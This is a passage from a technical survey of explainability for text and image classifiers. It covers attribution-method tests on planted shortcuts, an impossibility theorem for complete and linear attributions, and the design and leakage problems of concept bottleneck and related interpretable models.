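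Results also depend on which output is attributed. On toxic comments, Integrated Gradients with the mask baseline found the single token in 70% of texts when it attributed the raw score and in 28% with the probability. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 barely changed most results.

LIME's precision depends on the number of samples and on what replaces a removed word. On toxic comments, its precision for the single token in BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 samples to 1.00 with 3,000. In single sentences, its precision for the token in context was 0.88 with the unknown-word marker, 0.62 with mask tokens and 0.63 when LIME deleted the words. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT's fine-tuning had included the unknown-word marker but not the mask token. If so, the result supports Guide Labs' validity condition, since the replacement included in fine-tuning gave better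 explanations.

A developer with a real classifier doesn't know what the shortcut is, so they can't choose settings by seeing which ones reveal it. They can plant a shortcut of the kind they suspect in their own data, train a copy of the model on it, and use whichever method finds the shortcut. This takes extra training, and the result may not carry over to another kind of shortcut. Bastings and colleagues report only one training run for each model, so small differences in the table mean little.

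### A network with hand-set weights

The accuracy check is less convincing for the two-token shortcuts. Every text in the synthetic test set contains the complete shortcut, so a model that ignored the context token and used only "#0" or "#1" would also score 100%. The lone tokens in the training data discourage this but don't rule it out. If the LSTM did ignore the context token, the test would wrongly penalize a tool for not highlighting that token.

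In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give an image-based example of this problem. They trained a network on pictures in which objects at the center and at the edge were both meant to determine the label. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but further tests showed that it used only the objects at the edge.

They therefore built a network without training it. Its task is to name the color that covers the most pixels in a picture of colored patches on a dark background. To detect a target color (R, G, B), it computes

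C = max(0, I_R + I_G + I_B − 2)

for each pixel, where each I is 1 if the pixel has exactly the right amount of red, green or blue and 0 otherwise. C is therefore 1 only when all three match. Later layers add up the matches for each color. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, so it has the form of an ordinary small image classifier, but the researchers know exactly which pixels matter and that they all matter equally.

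A tool failed if its highlights had an F1 score below 0.5 when compared with the correct ones. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline, (0, 0, 0), and passed with the true background color, (20, 20, 20). These values go up to 255, so most people would struggle to tell the two colors apart. Occlusion also failed with black and passed with the true background color. LIME passed when Segment Anything divided the picture into regions and failed when an older segmentation algorithm did. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but failed when the sign of each attribution also had to be correct, because it gave positive and negative attributions to neighboring pixels of similar color.

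Failing this test shows that a method with those settings isn't reliable for every network. Passing it is much weaker evidence that the method is reliable, because trained classifiers don't count pixels of preset colors. Zhang and colleagues didn't test transformers or text.

Their network can also test the removal scores. In one version, any unfamiliar color triggers extra channels that disturb the output, much as a gray rectangle might disturb a trained classifier. With this disturbance, the ranking of tools by insertion score had a correlation of only 0.02 with the ranking by correct highlights, compared with 0.42 without it. For deletion, the correlation was 0.47 with the disturbance and 0.61 without it. This is direct evidence that off-distribution inputs can spoil removal tests, although the researchers designed the disturbance themselves and a real classifier's may be milder.

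### Shortcuts inside a language model

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names instead of invented tokens such as "#0", which are unlike anything in real text. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative. One actor's name appeared only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. Although the planted names were in only about 0.3% of the training data, inserting the "bad" name into positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "good" name into negative ones lowered it from 70% to 33%.

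The researchers then traced the shortcut through the network. They ran the model on the same review with a neutral name, copied parts of that run's internal activity into the original run, and measured how the output changed. The output depended on the first layer's processing of the name and on a few attention heads (units with their own sets of attention weights) near the end of the network. These heads focused on the name and pushed the output toward a label. When the researchers switched the heads off, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, which is strong evidence that the model used them.

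Eshuijs and colleagues based their own attribution method, HTA, on this finding. For each token, HTA multiplies the head's attention weight by how strongly the information the head would pass on favors one label over the other, then adds up the results across the important heads. They tested whether each method's scores could distinguish the planted name from a random one in the same place. HTA and LIME did about equally well, and both did better than Integrated Gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to choose a cutoff, and it runs the model once, while LIME runs it 3,000 times. However, they designed HTA after studying this shortcut in this kind of model, so the comparison favors it. They also warn that HTA could highlight a final period if the model had collected information from the whole sentence there.

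Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, also used GPT-2, but attributed its output to internal features, not words. They added a clause with a clear sentiment to neutral sentences and tested whether SHAP and similar methods could identify the features whose activity had changed. The score was 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they instead deleted the one sentiment word from a sentence, the score was only 0.52.

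They also found that agreement between tools is poor evidence of faithfulness. In their nonlinear classifier, scores from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. In a test of 116 features, the same three methods' scores correlated at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the measured size of each feature's effect. Developers who trust what all three tools highlight may be relying on an assumption that the tools share.

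### False alarms

An attribution tool might highlight a planted feature whether or not the model uses it, so a test must also include a model that doesn't use the feature. A small exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) makes this comparison. One classifier was trained on images in which a white square in the corner marked automobiles. It was 98.0% accurate on images with the square and 63.0% accurate on images without it. On marked images, the brightest point of the heatmap fell on that corner in 96% of cases with gradients and 100% with Grad-CAM. For a classifier that had never seen the square, the brightest point rarely fell there, so both tools passed.

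In other experiments the tools did much worse. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag in hand and knee X-rays and in photographs of dogs. They compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity on which two random images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. These are the results for tagged images:

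| Method | Hand X-rays: model uses the tag | Hand X-rays: model ignores it | Dogs: model uses the tag | Dogs: model ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image. For hand X-rays, the scores are higher when the model uses the tag. For dogs, the scores are nearly the same in both cases, and plain gradients resemble the tag-only heatmap slightly more when the model ignores the tag. Guided backpropagation has the highest scores in the first column, but it acts somewhat like an edge detector, so it outlines a tag whether or not the model uses it.

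*Feature salience* (2026) reports the same problem for five attribution methods, tested with a watermark on animal photographs. The watermark stood out in the heatmaps whether the model had learned to rely on it, had seen it equally often with every label, or had never seen it. The distribution of importance scores closely resembled that of a simple edge filter. A bright watermark in a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses it. Comparing the heatmaps with those of a model known to be free of the shortcut would help, but anyone who had such a model would probably use it in place of the classifier being tested.

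No published test of this kind appears to cover classifiers that read images and text together, or large models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest is DIME's artificial task, which used pairs of number lists with a known interaction. A suitable test for memes would plant a word that determines the label only when the picture contains a certain mark. The text results give some reason to expect attribution methods to do poorly on such a test, because most did worse on the token in context than on the single token.

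### The impossibility theorem

Better settings can't solve every problem. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that have both completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Suppose we want to know whether a classifier's score responds to small changes in the brightness of one watermark pixel. The photograph has a brightness of 0.8 there, and the baseline is black, or 0. Here are four possible models whose scores depend only on that pixel:

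| Model | Score at brightness 0 | Score at brightness 0.8 | Between 0.75 and 0.85 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | stays at 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | rises from 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | stays at 0.9 | 0 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | rises from 0.8 to 1.0 | 0 |

Completeness and linearity require the whole difference between the two scores to be attributed to the pixel, however the score changes in between. Models A and B therefore have the same attribution, even though only B responds to small changes. Models A and C behave identically near the photograph, but one has an attribution of 0.8 and the other has 0.

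A rule can use an attribution to classify a model as "responds" or "doesn't respond", possibly with some randomness. If any such rule outputs "responds" with probability p when the attribution is 0.8, it is right about B with probability p and wrong about A with the same probability. Its sensitivity, the chance of recognizing a model that responds, therefore can't be guaranteed to exceed p, and its specificity, the chance of recognizing one that doesn't, can't be guaranteed to exceed 1 − p.

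The general statement allows any two kinds of local behavior. Let g₀ and g₁ be two ways in which the score could vary as feature j moves within a distance δ of its actual value. Let F₀ and F₁ be the sets of models that behave in those ways, φ(f) the attribution for model f, and h(φ) the probability that the rule chooses g₁. Then

specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(φ(f)) for any f in F₀

sensitivity = the lowest value of h(φ(f)) for any f in F₁

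sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Guessing gives a sensitivity and specificity that sum to 1. For example, a rule that ignores the model and chooses g₁ with probability 0.3 has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7.

Like the table, the proof keeps the desired behavior near the input and bends the function farther away until the attribution takes any chosen value. This requires a baseline that includes values outside the neighborhood and a class of models rich enough to contain the bent functions. Functions made of straight segments joined end to end are enough, and networks of reasonable size with the common ReLU activation can produce them.

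### What the theorem leaves open

Sensitivity and specificity here refer to the worst model in each set, so the theorem doesn't show that attributions are useless for the models people train, which may not resemble the counterexamples. The theorem also concerns only behavior near the input, whereas an attribution of 0.8 in the table correctly measures how much the score differs between a black pixel and the actual one. Finally, the proof needs features with a range of values, such as brightness. It doesn't directly cover a word that is either present or absent, although the three skunk classifiers with identical Shapley values show a similar problem there.

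The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, because they aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient does show whether the score responds to a sufficiently small change, as expected, since that is what a gradient measures. In the table, the gradient would be 0 for models A and C and 2 for B and D.

The sign of a complete and linear attribution can disagree with the direction of the local slope in the average model, not only in the worst one. For a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, the two disagreed between a quarter and half of the time.

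Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on trained networks, using five tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three datasets of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset. For 20 examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and measured how the network's output changed. They then checked whether attributions could predict if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

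These results suggest that the theorem matters for more than unusual functions, although none of the datasets contained text. The image test was also very strict, since each feature was a single pixel, and few people read a heatmap that way. A method could fail it and still show correctly that a classifier relies on a watermark covering hundreds of pixels.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' advice is to define the question exactly and then run the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a score responds to one feature, one can try n random values within the range of interest and see whether the score changes. This never gives a false alarm, and it detects a real response with probability of at least

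1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in score that matters, δ is the range, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs are enough for a 92% chance. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, the researchers estimate about 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%.

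Adding or removing a watermark is usually enough to test whether a model uses it. Adebayo and colleagues used this kind of test to establish which of their models relied on a planted signal. They took images that the model didn't assign to the signal's class, added the signal, and counted how many the model then assigned to that class. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% switched and "normal" if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class. This count separated the models much more clearly than the heatmaps in the table above. A meme classifier can be tested in the same way, by putting the suspected word into other captions, or the suspected object into other pictures, and running the classifier again.

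### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Direct questions require a suspicion, and heatmaps might still be useful for finding one. Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier of dog breeds, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". Some received an explicit warning about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings for a classifier that relied on one:

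| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies. It was the only method with which people rejected the classifier, and they did so only after a warning. With SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal classifier and 3 for the one with the shortcut. That is some effect, but a 3 means people were undecided, and a hospital wouldn't want to rely on that. The result is much less encouraging than Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with wolves in snow, where most of the students who had trusted the classifier stopped trusting it once they saw its explanations.

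Heatmaps can also fail to reveal an unknown shortcut because the user may not look at an image that contains it. Some shortcuts are hard to see even in the right image. When Adebayo and colleagues blurred the backgrounds of one class's images, all four attribution methods did poorly at showing that the model relied on the blur, even to someone who knew about it. A heatmap might highlight the background, but it can't show that the model is responding to the blur.

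Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that heatmaps contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, on simple pictures of shapes. They trained another classifier to predict from a single heatmap which group a network belonged to, and tested it on networks it hadn't seen. With Integrated Gradients, its accuracy was 72% to 83% on one dataset and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second dataset, it was at least 98% accurate even for images that didn't contain the shortcut and belonged to unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of the shortcut in the heatmaps for those images.

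This is a real finding about heatmaps, but it doesn't provide a way to discover unknown shortcuts, because the detector was trained on 70 networks known to have the shortcut and 70 known not to. The detector may also have picked up some other difference between the two groups, since they were trained on different data.

Looking at many images at once may be more practical. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish horses from zebras, with a watermark on varying shares of the training images. It divided each picture into segments, ranked them by importance and averaged the ranks over the test set. With the watermark on 25% of training images, its average rank was about 2.3 among the 12 segments analyzed. Accuracy had changed by only 3.6%, so an ordinary accuracy test could easily have missed the problem. However,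 all the test images had the watermark, and someone had to treat it as a separate segment.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, also search the training data. Their method links a prediction to specific regions of individual training images, and they report that it revealed shortcuts, based on small patches, that conventional attribution had missed. If the same odd patch appears in a dozen influential training images, a developer can test whether the model relies on it, even if nothing in the image being classified looked suspicious.

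## How do models that predict through explicit steps work?

To find a shortcut in a black-box classifier, researchers must first suspect it and then test for it. Researchers who build explicit steps into a classifier want its named intermediate results to provide part of the answer immediately. The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model. Early versions were less accurate than ordinary neural networks. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the idea for modern networks, using only images.

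### Two parts and two losses

A concept predictor g turns the input x into k scores, one for each concept. A label predictor f turns those scores into the output:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The label predictor receives only the concept scores, hence the name "bottleneck". Koh and colleagues convert an existing network by resizing one layer to k units and training each unit to match one concept. The training data must therefore include the correct concepts c as well as the correct label y. For knee X-rays, the concepts were ten features that radiologists had graded, such as bone spurs, and the label was the severity of arthritis. For bird photographs, the concepts were 112 attributes, such as wing color, and the label was one of 200 species.

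Training involves two losses, which are measures of error that the software tries to reduce. The concept loss L_C compares the predicted concepts with the correct ones, and the label loss L_Y does the same for the label. In independent training, g learns to match the human concept labels, and f separately learns to predict y from those same human labels. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. In joint training, both learn at once by minimizing

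L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where the sum runs over the concepts and λ sets how much they count. With λ close to zero, the result is an ordinary black box with a narrow layer. A very large λ is equivalent to sequential training.

An independently trained f learns from correct concept values, but in use it receives g's imperfect predictions. Sequential training lets f give less weight to a concept that g often gets wrong. Joint training also lets the label loss change the concept scores. This can improve accuracy, but it makes leakage more likely, in which a concept's score contains information about the label that isn't part of the named concept.

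Researchers can also try to recover concepts from a trained black-box model by fitting a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to its internal activity. When Koh and colleagues did this with bird images, the probes had an average concept error of 9%, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. A probe also offers no clear way to change one concept and see how that affects the label.

### Three concepts for the skunk meme

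Suppose annotators have labeled thousands of memes for three concepts, and a label predictor with one weight per concept has learned to recognize mean ones. For the skunk meme, it makes this calculation:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption remarks on a smell | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Picture shows something that smells bad | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Caption becomes an insult beside this picture | 0.7 | 4 | 2.80 |
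| Bias (a fixed starting value) | | | −2.50 |
| Total | | | 1.15 |

The total is called the logit, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability: 1 / (1 + e^(−1.15)) ≈ 0.76. A moderator who thinks the caption is a sincere compliment can set the third concept to 0, which lowers the probability to about 0.16.

The calculation is simple because most of the processing happens earlier, in the concept detectors. Detecting a remark about smell requires only the caption, and detecting a skunk only the picture. The third concept depends on what the caption and picture mean together, which was the hard part of the original task. Its detector is a neural network that takes both as input, so the 0.7 is as hard to explain as the output of a classifier without concepts. A developer could run SHAP on that detector, but the highlights would have the same problems as before.

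Correcting one concept also doesn't update the others. If a user sets "picture shows something that smells bad" to 0, the probability falls only to 0.68, because the third score stays at 0.7 even though the reason for it no longer holds.

If the developer drops the third concept and uses a weight of 4 on each of the first two, with a bias of −6, the complete meme scores 0.69, and setting either concept to 0 brings the score below 0.1. This model is much easier to understand because each remaining concept concerns only one input. But it only adds up separate contributions from the caption and the picture, so it would fail on the funeral example. A small decision tree could handle that example and people could read it, but someone would have to foresee which combinations matter.

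### Correcting the concepts

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the dataset's labels. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. The independently trained model did best when all ten were corrected, as expected, since its label predictor was trained on correct concepts.

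Correcting concepts was harder in the bird task because, in the sequential and joint versions, f received each concept's logit, which has no fixed value for "absent" or "present". Koh and colleagues used the 5th percentile of the training values for "absent" and the 95th for "present". These choices are somewhat arbitrary, and the researchers suspect that they made corrections less effective.

The label also depends on how the concepts are passed to f. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compares three options. With soft concepts, f receives the scores unchanged, which gives a probability of 0.76 for the skunk meme. With hard concepts, each score is rounded to 0 or 1, so all three become 1 and the probability rises to 0.92. Sampling treats each score as the chance that the concept is present, draws many sets of zeros and ones, and averages the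 predictions, which gives about 0.69. Rounding reduces leakage but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

Simulated experts always know the right answer, so they can't show whether real users benefit. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people. In the first of two studies, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, with help from a text-only model that used six concepts, such as "time pressure". They were right 76% of the time without help, 81% when they saw only the model's label, and 83% when they also saw its concepts. Being able to change the concepts made no further difference. The concepts were most useful when the model was wrong. Participants who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right on 68% of those emails, compared with 55% for participants who saw only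 the label.

The second study used photographs of two species of sparrow. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that concepts help when the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people use the controls. The concept "Caption becomes an insult beside this picture" would probably not be easy to identify, since people often disagree about what counts as an insult.

### Concepts without human labels

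Few datasets come with 112 labeled attributes, so most later versions get their concepts from other models. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual "top-down" approach, which Label-free CBM and LaBo follow. The developer gives a language model the names of the labels and asks for features that help tell them apart. A vision-language model such as CLIP then measures how well each feature matches each training image, and these measurements replace the human labels. VLG-CBM adds an object detector to detect each concept in a specific region of the image. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares other variants, including some that require the developer to supply logical rules or graphs of how the concepts are related.

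Language models don't see the images when they write these lists, so the lists can include concepts that a photograph can't confirm. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, note that LaBo's concepts for a bird can include where it breeds. *V2C-CBM* (2025) avoids such phrases by starting from a vocabulary of common words and using unlabeled images to find the relevant ones. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) takes its concepts from descriptions of images, and participants in its user study could identify most of those concepts in the pictures.

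*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order and names the concepts last. The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an encoder's vector as a combination of a few unnamed patterns from a large collection. The concept model is then built in rounds, with a black-box classifier as its teacher. In each round, the software finds the inputs on which the two differ most, looks at the words or image regions that only the teacher relies on, and adds the pattern that best accounts for the difference. This usually selects a few dozen patterns, which another system names by testing what activates them. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the names, which is feasible for dozens of concepts but not for thousands. They applied the method to images and to text, but not to the two together.

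All these methods save labeling work, but they make the scores harder to trust. A score of 0.8 for "picture shows something that smells bad" now means that CLIP computed a high similarity between the phrase and the picture, and no person has confirmed that the picture shows something like a skunk.

Many of these models also compute the concepts with one linear layer and the label with another. Tapli and colleagues point out that two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. If W_c produces the concepts from the encoder's vector z, and W_f produces the label scores from the concepts, then W_f(W_c z) = Wz for a single matrix W. With enough concepts, the model can therefore copy an ordinary linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. To prevent this, they add a nonlinear step to the concept predictor.

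### Bottlenecks that take an image and text

Until recently, "multimodal" concept models mostly used language to help classify images. *Graph-Integrated Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Model* (Lin, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a model that can take a short text hint along with an image. If the hint's vector is close enough to a concept's vector, the software sets that concept to 1. The hint thus acts as an automatic correction, although a similarity test might treat "no sign of fluid" as a hint that fluid is present. A graph transformer, which is a black box, then predicts the label.

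*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that classifies news articles from a photograph and an abstract. CLIP encodes each separately, the model joins the two vectors end to end, and a concept layer turns them into 195 concept scores. For each label, the final layer passes every score through its own curve and adds up the results. Users can plot the curves to see exactly how this layer uses the scores. For example, a higher score for "athletic performance" favors "Sports" up to a point, after which the curve flattens. Users can also correct any of the scores.

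The weak point for memes is how the concepts get their training labels. Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed the concepts. One model then compared each concept with the photograph, another compared it with the text, and the software added the two results to produce the label. For the concept "caption becomes an insult beside this picture", the models would compare the phrase with the skunk alone and with the caption alone, so the label would miss what the two mean together. This matters little for telling sports from food, the kind of task Moreau and colleagues tested.

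In misinformation detection, some concepts concern the relation between image and text. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) use questions such as "Is the image contextually inconsistent with the caption?" in *Probabilistic Concept Graph Reasoning for Multimodal Misinformation Detection*. Their system finds new questions by collecting examples it classifies badly and asking a multimodal language model what makes them misleading. It runs for at most six rounds, adding no more than five questions in each, and rejects questions that are too similar to existing ones or nearly always get the same answer. It then arranges the questions in layers and multiplies their probabilities, so the result behaves roughly like a logical "and".

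The training loss rewards correct "real" or "fake" labels and keeps the concepts distinct from one another, but it has no term for whether the answers to the questions are right. The exception is a dataset that already labels types of manipulation, which can serve as concepts with known answers. For each question, the system also receives a short description of the post that a language model wrote with that question in mind, which should help. But without such labels, nothing forces the score for "inconsistent with the caption" to measure inconsistency, and it could come to measure any feature that predicts fake news.

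*ReVR* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing vision-language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, without retraining it. The model gives each concept two scores, one for how strongly the evidence suggests real news and one for fake news. A small transformer combines these scores with a record of how reliable each concept was on the training data. The vision-language model also picks three relevant concepts and reasons about them in sentences to reach its own verdict. When the two verdicts differ, a logistic regression chooses between them. If it chooses the transformer's verdict, the vision-language model writes the explanation afterward, so the explanation is post-hoc even though *ReVR* has a concept layer. Someone could change a concept score and rerun the transformer, but couldn't work out the effect by hand, as they could in the skunk example.

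The model in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) joins image and text through a shared list of concepts. One layer scores the picture on each concept, and another scores the text. The model multiplies the two scores for each concept, adds up the largest products and scales the total, so a reader can see which shared concepts produced a match. But the text in these experiments is a class name or a search query, and the output measures how well it fits the picture. "Smell" could score highly for the caption, the skunk and the roses, so the products can show what a picture and a caption have in common without showing whether one turns the other into an insult.

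### Turning the picture into words

In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan and colleagues use sentences as the bottleneck. A vision-language model writes several captions for each image, the software removes any class names, and a text classifier predicts the label from the captions alone, so whatever the captions omit can't affect the label. Users can read and edit the captions. The paper covers only image classification, but *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) similarly represents each meme as a description of the picture together with the meme's text, partly so that people can check the input for errors.

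For the skunk meme, the classifier might receive "a skunk standing on grass" followed by the caption. If the description said "cat", a moderator could correct it. But the captioning model and the text classifier are both black boxes, and the text classifier has to infer the insult. Cagliyan and colleagues explain the text classifier's decisions by using gradients to find candidate phrases, then measuring how far the score falls when they remove each one, so their method still relies on a post-hoc explanation despite its explicit step.

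For the 20 bird species that the model most often got wrong, adding the correct species' top-ranked phrase to the captions raised accuracy from 41.7% to 55.5%. Some improvement was likely, because the top-ranked phrases were ones whose removal had lowered that species' score. The result shows that the classifier responds to edits, but a user who didn't already know the species wouldn't know which phrase to add.

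### Selecting the words first

Select-then-predict models highlight parts of the input, as attribution methods do, but use those highlights to make the prediction. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks on text. The first selects words, and the second predicts the label from those words alone. Training penalizes selections that are long or scattered. The two networks learn together, which is difficult because each word is either selected or left out, so the software can't compute an ordinary gradient through the selection.

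In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) select words and make predictions in separate stages. They train an ordinary text classifier, use attention or gradients to score the words in its input, and train a second classifier on only the highest-scoring words. The scores don't have to explain the first classifier faithfully, because the second one makes the prediction.

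Once the selection is fixed, the discarded words have no effect on the label. No attribution tool can guarantee this for an ordinary classifier. But the selection doesn't show why the model chose those words or how the second network combined them. A user can add or remove a word and run the second network again to see whether the label changes. An image-and-text version could pass on only "smell" and the region showing the skunk, and a reader would know that the grass played no part in the final prediction. The reader would still need a test to find out whether the second network needed both parts or only one.

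### Named operations and programs

Modular models divide a task into operations. Neural module networks, which Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2016, answer questions about images by assembling small networks with jobs such as finding an object or describing its color. Newer systems, such as ViperGPT (2023), have a language model write a short program that calls existing vision models. For the skunk meme, a program might do this:

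1. Find the animal in the picture. Result: a skunk.
2. Check whether that animal is known for smelling bad. Result: yes.
3. Check whether the caption remarks on how someone smells. Result: yes.
4. If both answers are yes, output "mean".

The computer executes the program exactly as written, so step 4 always follows from steps 2 and 3. A reader can see how the program combines the image and the text, which was hidden inside the third concept in the bottleneck model. Black boxes still produce the answers in the first three steps and choose the program. Users can correct a wrong answer or rewrite a line. Neural module networks are harder to check because their parts are usually trained together from the final answers, so a part named "find" may do something else.

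This approach suits questions whose wording gives the steps for answering them, such as "What color is the object to the left of the dog?" The wording of "Is this meme hateful?" doesn't provide any steps. A language model could write a new program for each meme, but it would have to understand the joke before it could write the four steps above.

### Comparison with stored cases

Prototype models classify an input by comparing it with stored examples. In *Explainable Classification of Internet Memes*, Thakur, Ilievski and colleagues applied this idea to Hateful Memes and to MAMI, the collection of misogynistic memes. They use existing encoders to turn each meme into a vector. In one version, they join CLIP's vector for the image to a text model's vector for the words. A method called xDNN then finds clusters of memes with the same label and stores a prototype for each cluster. A new meme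 gets the label of the most similar prototype.

The last step is exact, because the prototype that the user sees determined the label. The similarity score is opaque, because it shows that the encoders gave two memes similar vectors but not whether the memes share an animal, a joke or a style of lettering. The skunk meme could easily match a harmless meme with another skunk. ProtoPNet, an image classifier from 2019, locates the resemblance more precisely by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, so it can show that a bird's head resembles a particular stored head.

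Thakur and colleagues also built a version that looks almost the same to a user, but it predicts the label with an ordinary neural classifier and then retrieves the training memes with the most similar vectors as a post-hoc explanation. If a moderator deletes one of these memes from the database because it is mislabeled, the explanation changes but the prediction doesn't, whereas deleting a bad prototype from xDNN can change the prediction.

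## Does the prediction really rest on the steps shown?

When a concept bottleneck model shows a moderator the score "caption remarks on a smell: 0.9" beside the label "mean", the listed scores can mislead the moderator about how the model reached that label in two ways. The label predictor may also receive information that the moderator doesn't see. Or the label may depend on the scores alone, but the scores may contain information other than what their names describe. Researchers call this extra information "leakage" in both cases.

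Leakage usually raises accuracy, so a model with a lot of it can look better than one with none.

### How a label can hide in a score

Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Nearly all cats and dogs have both, so the concepts shouldn't help. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use this example to explain how a model can cheat. It could learn scores like these (the numbers are made up):

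| Animal | "Fur" | "Tail" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Dog | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Every score correctly indicates that the feature is present, but the label predictor only has to check which score is higher to predict the label. Training strongly favors this pattern. If the concept loss for a feature that is present is −ln(score), two scores of 0.95 give a total loss of 0.1026, while 0.96 and 0.94 give 0.1027. With that increase of about 0.0001, the label loss can fall from 0.69, the loss for guessing between two labels, to almost zero.

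Correcting a concept can then make the prediction worse. If a user looking at a dog confirms that it has fur by setting "fur" to 1, its value rises above the value for "tail" and the model changes its answer to "cat".

Joint training is an obvious possible cause of leakage, but leakage can also occur when the concept predictor is trained without the labels. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) suggested training it this way in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested the suggestion in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always 0. A label predictor given these values could only guess and would be right half the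 time. With the concept predictor's scores instead, it was right 69% of the time.

The concept predictor was trained without any 4s or odd-or-even labels. But its scores varied slightly from digit to digit, and the variation partly followed the main differences between the images. Position along the direction in which the images varied most was enough on its own to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that a concept score's usefulness for predicting a label isn't evidence that the concept is related to that label. If a model's score for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, tremors and Parkinson's may still be only weakly related in the data.

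A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another of their tests, the label was positive if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model scored only two of them. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The correct values of the two known concepts gave an AUC of 0.875, but a jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. A spare, unnamed score added to hold the missing concept did not reliably do so.

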